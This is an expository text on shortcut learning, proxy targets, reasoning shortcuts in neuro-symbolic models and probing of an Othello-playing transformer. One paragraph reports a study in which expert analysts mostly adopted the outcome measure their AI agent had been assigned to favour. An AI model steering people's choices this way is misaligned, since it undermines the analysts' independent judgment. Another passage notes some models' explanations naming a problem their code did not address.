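The usual measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new patients from the pool, but only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It scored 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana.

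Other differences between the hospitals could explain these results, so the best evidence comes from a further experiment. Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the pool and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the pool and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but every unbalanced training set produced a significant drop there.

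Early models for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger cue, because researchers often took the images of infected patients from one source and all the others from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. They then swapped the left-right markers between images of infected and uninfected patients. The marker typical of infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers is an intervention like those in Section 1, but on the input instead of an internal variable.

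### What data from other hospitals can reveal

Images from a new hospital expose a marker cue because the marker no longer goes with the disease there, but bills from a new hospital may not expose the problem with predicting cost. If Black patients there also have trouble getting care, their bills will be lower too, and the score will still predict them accurately. The manufacturer's national data revealed the bias because they included chronic conditions, and millions of additional bills alone would not have revealed it.

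Testing at new hospitals also misses some wrong cues. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and do well at every hospital that treats patients this way. It would still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women in both places have COVID-19, a network can use sex as a cue and pass the external test. Editing the image can reveal such a cue if someone thinks of the right edit. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also notes that collecting more of the same data does not reliably fix the problem.

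The two faults can also occur together. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. A definite diagnosis requires an invasive catheter test, which doctors order for a minority of patients. The team trained three current ECG models on patients who had the test, to predict whether doctors would then open or bypass an artery. Among tested patients, the AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the team measured deaths and other major cardiac events over 30 days, and the AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478. That is worse than guessing, because patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

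Their explanation is that some kinds of the disease don't show on an ECG, so doctors find them through symptoms or blood tests. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 100 of them have the disease. Doctors test 90 of those 100, because of their symptoms, and 90 of the other 900. Half of the tested patients have the disease, but only about 1% of the untested ones do. Suppose also that 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs are ill, and that doctors test 90% of them whether or not they are ill. A model that learns only from tested patients will rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, 50% against 40%. That ranking is correct for tested patients but badly wrong for untested ones, of whom about 1% with normal ECGs and 40% with abnormal ECGs are ill.

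Changing the target changed the result here too. Using records from Chongqing in China, the team trained models on particular diagnoses and tried them on the untested American patients. Models trained on types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. A model trained on all of these diagnoses combined scored 0.687 on American patients who had undergone the test, but 0.517, close to guessing, on untested patients at the same hospital. Trying it only on tested patients would have revealed little of this weakness, even though the hospital was on another continent.

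Cardiac events can have causes other than a missed diagnosis, so the study can't show exactly how many ill patients the models missed. But the reversal appeared in all three models, and it also appeared when the team counted only deaths.

### If every target is a proxy

Nobody can measure need directly, so any target will be a proxy. A count of chronic conditions omits undiagnosed ones, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable. Need is itself a proxy for benefit from the programme, and a very ill patient may gain little from an extra nurse. Choosing cost also made some sense, since one purpose of the programme was to save money.

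Some proxies are better than others. If cost differed from need only because of random billing errors, the score would be less accurate about need, but it would not systematically favour either race. Unequal access to care makes the error depend on the patient's race. Anyone choosing a target should therefore find out why the proxy differs from the intended quantity, and whether that cause affects some of the people being ranked more than others.

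It also helps to train on several defensible targets and compare the patients each model selects. The choice of target matters little if the lists are nearly the same, but someone has to justify it if they differ as much as they did in 2019. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the target. The ECG results add two more requirements: the inputs must contain evidence about the target, and the evaluation must include the kind of patients on whom doctors will use the model.

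Analysts can now leave these choices to language models, which may not make them well. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. In their own experiment, they asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk predictors, including one for a synthetic version of the 2019 hospital data. They tested whether the models accounted for the effect of a care programme on costs. Such a programme may lower its patients' costs, so a predictor trained on everyone's bills can underestimate what those patients would cost without help. One acceptable remedy is to train only on patients outside the programme.

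Without a hint, none of the 180 health-care answers from the six older models dealt with this, and only 3 of the 150 from the five newer ones did. In another 60 of those 150, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't deal with it. A plain description of the programme and of how the hospital would use the predictions raised the newer models' success rate to 99%. Zhang and Coston kept cost as the outcome throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether any of the models would have proposed predicting illness instead.

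## Adding digits and stopping at lights: correct answers from wrong concepts

In the hospital cases, either the target was wrong or the data offered a misleading cue. A model's variables can also refer to the wrong things when the target is right and the data are clean and complete. The clearest examples come from *neuro-symbolic predictors*, which work in two stages. First, a neural network takes an image and assigns values to a few named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Then fixed rules written by a person turn those concepts into a label, such as "stop".

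The rules give engineers some control, because a car whose rules require it to stop at red lights can't classify a light as red and drive on. But the training data usually include only the labels, such as whether the driver stopped, because annotating every concept in every image takes more work. So training adjusts the network until its concepts, passed through the rules, give the right labels.

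Here, a concept named "pedestrian" may not detect pedestrians, although it would in a hand-written program like SHRDLU. The name only marks a place in the rules, and the network can fill that place with anything that produces the right labels. In this failure, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*, the predictor gets the labels right and obeys the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on it.

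### Four digits and sixty readings

A standard toy task is to add two handwritten digits. The network assigns each picture a value from 0 to 9 separately, and the rule adds the two values. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set of only two examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5, labeled 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2, labeled 5.

Write $v_4$ for the value that the network gives to pictures of a 4, and so on. The two examples require

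$$v_4 + v_5 = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad v_3 + v_2 = 5.$$

The value $v_4$ can be anything from 0 to 9 and determines $v_5$, which gives 10 possibilities. Likewise, $v_3$ can be anything from 0 to 5, which gives 6. Only one of the 60 combined assignments is the intended one. Another maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4, and still gives the correct sum every time.

A third example, a 4 and a 2 with the label 6, adds a third equation. Choosing $v_2$ then determines the other three values, and only six assignments keep all four between 0 and 9.

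| Picture | A | B | Intended | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A fourth example, two 2s with the label 4, requires $2v_2 = 4$ and leaves only the intended column.

Someone who looked at a few pictures could repair columns A, E and F by renaming the values, because each kind of picture still has its own value. Renaming can't repair column B, where the 3 and the 5 share a value, or column D, where the 2 and the 4 share one.

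The new examples helped because they contained new combinations. A million more pictures of 4s and 5s with the label 9 would not have ruled out any of the 60 assignments. The possible assignments are also limited because the network classifies each picture separately. If it took in both pictures at once, it could give the same 4 different values depending on the other picture. It could then solve the four examples independently, in $10 \times 6 \times 7 \times 5 = 2{,}100$ ways.

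### A car that has seen everything

For some rules, even training on every possible combination is not enough. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. This is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam scenes. The training data contain all four kinds of scene many times, with no mistakes in the labels.

When the road is clear and the light isn't red, the network must report no pedestrian and no red light, since any other report would stop the car. In each of the other three scenes, the right label is "stop", which the network can reach by reporting a pedestrian, a red light, or both. With three choices in each of three scenes, the network can learn $3^3 = 27$ deterministic maps from the true pair of concepts to the reported pair, all of which make the car drive identically. One map swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports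 only a red light whenever the car has to stop.

In Section 1, a second stage could adapt to undo any invertible change in the first. The rules here can't adapt, so most rearrangements of the concepts would produce wrong labels. The exceptions are rearrangements that leave the rule's output unchanged, and a rule that uses "or" allows many of them.

The wrong concepts become a problem when someone reuses the network under another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Suppose its emergency rule is to go if and only if no pedestrian is present, but its network has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light. If a pedestrian steps onto the road while the light is green, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

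Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another 8 would never do that, but would hold it at a red light with nobody on the road. The remaining 4 always give the right decision.

If the engineers had trained the network on both rules from the start, only those 4 maps would have fitted the labels. All of them report pedestrians correctly. They also report a red light correctly when there is no pedestrian, because the car has to stop in ordinary driving and the network can no longer make it stop by falsely reporting a pedestrian. But when a pedestrian is present, the report about the light doesn't change what either rule tells the car to do. The network can then report the light correctly, report the opposite, always report red or never report red. The second task therefore fixes what "pedestrian" refers to, but it leaves "red light" undetermined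 in the half of the scenes that contain a pedestrian. That would matter to a city that wanted to use the cars' reports to find broken traffic lights.

A shortcut harms anyone who relies on the variables' names, but not someone who wants only correct decisions under the original rule. When a car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation it outputs may list a red light as the reason. An engineer may even prove formally that the car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is on. The proof will be valid, but it won't show that the car always stops for pedestrians.

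### When the labels settle the concepts

Let $g$ be the true concepts in a scene, $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into a label, and $\alpha$ the map from true concepts to the network's concepts. Let $S$ be the set of combinations that occur in training. Leaving aside networks that hedge between several reports, $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it and

$$\alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some } g, \quad\text{but}\quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in S.$$

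The $g$ in the first condition may be a combination that never came up in training.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved that the number of deterministic solutions is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in S\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every map that the network can learn, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the intended map gives the number of shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine a single label. It puts the counting above into symbols, and it adds a guarantee that these maps are exactly the deterministic models with the best possible fit.

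The number grows quickly. If $M$ combinations share a label, that label multiplies the count by $M^M$, provided that all of them occur in training and the network can learn any map. The car has three combinations for "stop" and one for "go", so its count is $3^3 \times 1^1 = 27$. A label with ten combinations would contribute a factor of ten billion. Listing the candidate maps by hand also soon becomes impractical, since two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 maps and three allow more than 16 million. A program called *countrss* estimates the count for tasks in which the network processes each object separately.

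A network can also hedge by splitting its probability between concepts. If it gives 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only", the car still stops with certainty. Any other split works too, so wherever there are two solutions there are infinitely many. A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, restated in the survey by Marconato and colleagues, gives a condition under which checking the deterministic maps is enough. The condition is that hedging between concepts with different labels always lowers the model's confidence in its label. If this holds and the intended map is the only deterministic solution, every model with the best possible fit recovers the true concepts. Systems that use probabilistic logic meet the condition, while systems that use fuzzy logic meet it only with suitable operators.

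That theorem assumes a perfect fit and unlimited data. For finite data, the survey describes a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for a single network that reads $k$ independent inputs one at a time. The result requires that when all $k$ inputs share the same concept, the label is different for each concept. Addition meets this condition because $0+0$, $1+1$ and $2+2$ are all different, which is also why two 2s settled the example above. The concept error then shrinks at least as fast as the $k$-th root of the label error. For pairs of digits, a label error of 1 in 10,000 limits the concept error to roughly 1 in 100, up to a constant factor.

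Exclusive or (XOR) fails the condition, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. A network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still predict every label correctly.

### What each remedy removes

The formula has four adjustable parts: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the maps that the network can learn, and the condition that a solution must meet, which depends on the training objective. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues traced shortcuts to these four causes and derived remedies from them. For the car and for the digits with only the first two sums, we can count the solutions that remain under several of these remedies.

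| Change to the training | Digit assignments left | Driving maps left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 27 |
| The concepts must allow reconstruction | 36 | 6 |
| A second task | 4 (the product) | 4 (the emergency rule) |
| Concept labels | 1 (for one 2 and one 4) | 1 (for every "stop" scene) |
| A separate reading for each concept | 60 (already in place) | 1 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and some extra variables for style. The network can't do this if a 3 and a 5 share a value, so reconstruction rules out such assignments. But swapping the concepts for pedestrians and red lights loses no information, so reconstruction doesn't rule out that error. Reconstruction is also hard on real streets, where the second network would have to redraw the pedestrian and everything behind him.

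A second task works better if its answer depends on something that doesn't affect the first task's answer. Predicting both the sum and the product still allows more than the intended reading of these two examples, although Marconato and colleagues state that it leaves only that one. Neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so the network can still exchange the 4 with the 5, the 3 with the 2, or both. Predicting whether the first digit is larger would rule out those exchanges. The sum and this comparison leave 15 assignments, and adding the product reduces them to one.

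Editing the rules can have the same effect without another task. A rule that forbids red and green lights at the same time would stop the network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light, if the data include pedestrians at green lights. But nobody can edit the rules of addition to make them less ambiguous.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy and the most expensive. A flexible network can fit the labels on the annotated combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case annotators have to label every combination. The full version of BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, and therefore more than two million possible combinations. Large pretrained models could supply the labels instead, but the survey cites findings from 2025 that such models still miss some basic visual concepts.

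In the last row of the table, one network receives only the input relevant to pedestrians and another only the input relevant to lights, so a lone pedestrian can stop the car only through the variable "pedestrian". But somebody first has to find the pedestrians and lights in the image, by drawing boxes or running an object detector, and much of the grounding then comes from those boxes.

### Results on benchmarks

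These counts show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the training data. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, and Semantic Loss trains an ordinary network with an added penalty for breaking the rules. The team kept training until it had 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of those models had learned a shortcut. When the network had to process each picture separately, none had.

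Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data lacked some combinations. In a harder version, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false detections.

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
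| Sums, training on labels only | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Digits, training on labels only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digits, with some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digits, with concept labels and an entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Digits, with reconstruction as well | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Guessing a digit at random would score about 10, so the scores near zero mean the networks had learned a consistent but wrong reading of the digits. The entropy term encourages the network to use all the digit values about equally often. It has no theoretical guarantee, and on its own it did not improve the digit scores for DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss, but it helped a great deal when combined with concept labels.

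In a small experiment with three pairs of digits, learning a second task greatly improved the networks' scores on the digits. Networks that learned only to add scored 0, while those that also learned to multiply scored between 98.3 and 99.8.

On the full driving data, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so choosing between the models by their driving decisions would have favored the one with worse concepts. Shortcuts don't fully explain the low concept score, since even a network that learned its concepts entirely from labels scored only 60.3. Some of the annotations are poor, particularly for the concepts that matter for turning left.

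More recent work needs fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses one labelled example of each concept, along with altered copies of it. The network places every picture in an internal space and classifies a new one by its distance from the labelled examples. Training goes through digit pairs that have the right sum and favours those that best match the pictures. With the same restriction to all-even and all-odd pairs in training, digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the possible solutions without labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, it was 99%, compared with 32%.

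This method suits handwritten digits because most 7s look alike. But a pedestrian may be a child on a pavement or a dark shape in the rain, and one example won't represent both. The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists both labelled examples of this kind and full concept labels among the remedies that fail to remove every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

### Making the ambiguity visible

If no practical remedy removes an ambiguity, it would help to have a model that is uncertain about the concepts that remain ambiguous. Ordinary predictors lack this uncertainty, and a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights usually does so with high confidence.

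A method called *bears* trains several networks, typically five to ten, using an objective that pushes them towards different solutions, and averages their predictions. When only a pedestrian is present, one network may label it a pedestrian and another a red light, so the average is uncertain about both concepts. If the rules and data determine the concept of a green light, all the networks have to agree on it, and the average remains confident. The user then knows which concepts to distrust, and an annotator knows which to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way worked better than relying on the confidence of a single ordinary predictor.

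A single network has trouble expressing this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. For the lone pedestrian, the network ought to give 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". If it gives each concept 50% independently, it also gives 25% to "neither", and the rules give the car a 25% probability of driving on. A newer method, NeSyDM, fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It matched or beat *bears* while training only one model.

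Comparing several models is useful even without these methods. If two models fit the labels perfectly but disagree about a concept, the labels don't determine that concept. Agreement is weaker evidence because models can all learn the same wrong concept, like the forecasters in Section 1 that all track daylight.

### Without rules or labels

Most networks have no written rules and learn their second stage along with the first, so the second stage can be wrong too. Suppose a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second from the first. That gives the right answer for every kind of pair in training, but $-1$ instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Marconato and colleagues use a task like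 this to illustrate *joint* reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the learned rule or both can be wrong. Concept labels would not help here, since the concepts are already correct.

If the labels go too, only the inputs are left. Nonlinear independent component analysis is the attempt to recover independent sources from signals that mix them in some unknown way, such as two voices from two microphones. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone can't identify the sources. Take two continuous readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, and define

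$$u_1 = P(X_1 \leq x_1), \qquad u_2 = P(X_2 \leq x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The first number, $u_1$, is the rank of $x_1$ among all the first microphone's readings. The second is the rank of $x_2$ among the second microphone's readings at the times when the first microphone read $x_1$. These two numbers are always independent, whatever the true sources were, and together they determine the original readings. They therefore meet every requirement for being the sources, even though $u_1$ is only the first microphone's reading on a new scale and still mixes both voices.

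Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for *disentanglement*, which means learning a separate variable for each factor behind an image, such as an object's size and its colour. If two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, then so do

$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and a model that uses this pair can produce exactly the same images. Other independent distributions allow the same trick after a change of scale. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

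Further assumptions can exclude the mixed variables. Suppose we also know whether each image comes from day or night, and the variance of $z_1$ is 1 by day and 4 at night, while that of $z_2$ is always 1. The mixed pair is still independent by day, but at night its covariance is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so a method that requires independence under both conditions will reject it. Later theorems extend this idea to nonlinear mixing, showing that if the conditions vary enough, the sources can be recovered up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Other theorems assume that each source affects only a few things, that there are several views of the same scene, or that the mixing function belongs to a restricted family.

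An engineer needs some reason to think the assumption holds in the particular case. The variables recovered under the theorems also have no names, so someone still has to look at examples to find out which one is size and which is colour.

Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, without written rules for what their variables should be. The theorem in Section 1 shows that equal predictions can fix a model's variables up to a linear map. *All or None*, a paper from 2025, proves a related result about linear patterns, for example that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds in every model with the same predictions or in none. This makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of one training run, but it doesn't settle what a single variable is about, since a linear map can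 still mix the variables.

As of August 2026, Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models take reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the theory was built for models with separate concepts and rules. They point to related cases, such as Stein and colleagues' 2025 finding that language models that had to invent concepts and write programs with them sometimes produced poorly grounded symbols but still achieved high accuracy.

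An older example, from Jiang and Bansal (2019), concerns questions that take two steps. To say in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, a model should first identify J. R. R. Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But it can also skip the first step and pick the city associated with "Orange Free State". To tell the difference, we can ask the same question about the author of *Dracula*, who was born in Dublin. A model that still answers "Bloemfontein" probably did not identify the author.

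## An Othello board inside a move predictor: reading a variable and using it

A model can name Tolkien's birthplace without first identifying Tolkien. Researchers could check whether it does by looking for that intermediate step inside the model, but with ordinary text nobody can list everything the model ought to represent. Board games are easier to study because a short program can compute the position after any list of moves. Researchers therefore know which quantity to look for and what its value should be.

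Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times during a game.

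Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. The input represented each of the 60 squares where a player can move as a numbered word. Nothing in it showed that A4 is next to A5, what the rules are, or even that there is a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the convention that links each word to a square among the game's "bridge principles". It then examines, as Li and colleagues did, whether the network has variables for what is on those squares.

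After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any of the games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

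Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with 25.4% for the random network. The trained network therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

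Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white.

| Way of reading the board | Squares wrong, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Most common content of the square at that point in a game | 38.2% |
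| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 1.3% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Then the colour is

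$$c = m \times t,$$

with 1 for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ with any weights it likes, but it can't multiply them. (This is the XOR problem from Section 1 in another notation.) If the network stores $m$, a linear probe for colour can find the empty squares but has to guess at the rest. About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that found all of them and tossed a coin for the others would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe for colour was right 75% of the time.

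In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural quantities, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. "Black" only means the player who moved first. A probe may therefore fail because researchers looked for the wrong quantity, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

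Being free to choose the quantity is risky, since anyone who tries enough quantities will find one that fits. I don't think this matters much here, because what Armstrong would call the key for turning "black" into "mine" is very short. It only swaps two labels on every other move, and using it made a simpler probe more accurate than the complicated one.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing its activations partway through the calculation. For example, they could take a position with a white disc on E6, adjust the activations until the probe read a black disc there, and let the network finish. They then compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves in the edited position, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

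Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned those positions from its training games.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector to the activations, in the direction their linear probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing the owner of a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

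Both teams had to edit several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back to its old colour, presumably because the network could still draw on the original moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't explain everything, because from about the middle of the game the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right. Late in a game, more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder calculation may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988.

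### A probe that does the work itself

The worry about powerful probes from Section 1 applies here, since a probe could replay the game itself if the activations preserve the list of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to read the part of speech of each English word from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then defined

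$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6.

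A control has to resemble the real task, however, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this one doesn't. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can do well by memorisation. The best control also depends on what else could reveal the answer. In Othello, the number of moves played reveals how full the board is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by shuffling the true labels among states at the same position in a sequence, so that position alone can't explain a probe's advantage over the control.

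Guessing the most common content of each square at each move gets 38.2% wrong, so the move number can't account for the probes' success. The nonlinear probes failed on the random network, even though its activations preserve some information about the moves, so these probes can't work out the board from just any record of a game. Training might still have arranged the moves in a form that made this easy. That explanation is much less plausible for the linear probes, because a weighted sum can do little of the computation needed to track discs that change colour repeatedly.

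### An intervention that takes another route

An edit can also change the output in the right way through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose the heating forecaster from Section 1 has three hidden units. Unit $C$ holds the temperature, and the forecast depends on it. Unit $A$ also holds the temperature, but the second stage ignores it. Unit $B$ is 0 on every ordinary day. The forecast in megawatts is

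$$100 - 3C - 6B.$$

On a 10-degree day, $A$ and $C$ are 10, $B$ is 0, and the forecast is 70. A probe along the direction that combines $A$ and $B$ equally reads the temperature perfectly because of $A$. To make the day look like a 15-degree day, a researcher moves the activations along this direction until the probe reads 15, which raises both $A$ and $B$ by 2.5. The forecast falls to $100 - 30 - 15 = 55$, the same as the forecast for 15 degrees.

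The probe and the intervention both succeed, but the network never uses this direction to forecast anything. The probe's reading came entirely from $A$, while the intervention's effect came entirely from $B$. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called results of this kind interpretability illusions, though Wu and colleagues have disputed their argument.

To rule this out, we need evidence about how the unedited network works. Nanda and colleagues compared the "empty" direction with the direction in which the first layer normally records that a player has moved on a square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite, so the unedited network does write along the direction they edited. Their evidence for "mine" and "yours" is less direct. Some parts of the network attend only to the player's own moves, and others only to the opponent's.

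A more general objection concerns *causal abstraction*, the idea behind many intervention tests. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, mentioned in Section 1, shows that this requirement rules out almost nothing if any map is allowed. The theorem mainly requires that the activations still identify the input and that some setting of them can produce each output. The map can then compute the algorithm's output from the input and assign activations that produce it.

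Their experiments suggest that it helps to restrict the map and to test it on cases unlike those used to find it. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the language model had learned the task. Complicated maps, which can fit even untrained networks, failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data.

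The Othello edits do fairly well on both counts. Nanda and colleagues used a fixed direction for each square and state, and Li and colleagues' edits worked on boards that can't occur in a game. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference for linear maps, and nobody in the Othello debate has formally justified it either.

### Does the network learn new things in terms of the board?

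Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reasoned that a network with a model of the board should use it when it learns something new from a few examples. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this without decoding the activations. They also used the probe to test whether a network trained on orbits had learned gravity.

For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so all lists of moves that led to the same board had the same label. They made 100 data sets of 100 examples each this way, fine-tuned (trained a little further) a separate copy of the network on each data set, and compared the copies' predictions on other lists of moves.

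Write $\phi(X)$ for the board after the list of moves $X$, and $\hat m_D(X)$ for the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$. Let $\mathbb{1}(y,y')$ be 1 if two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

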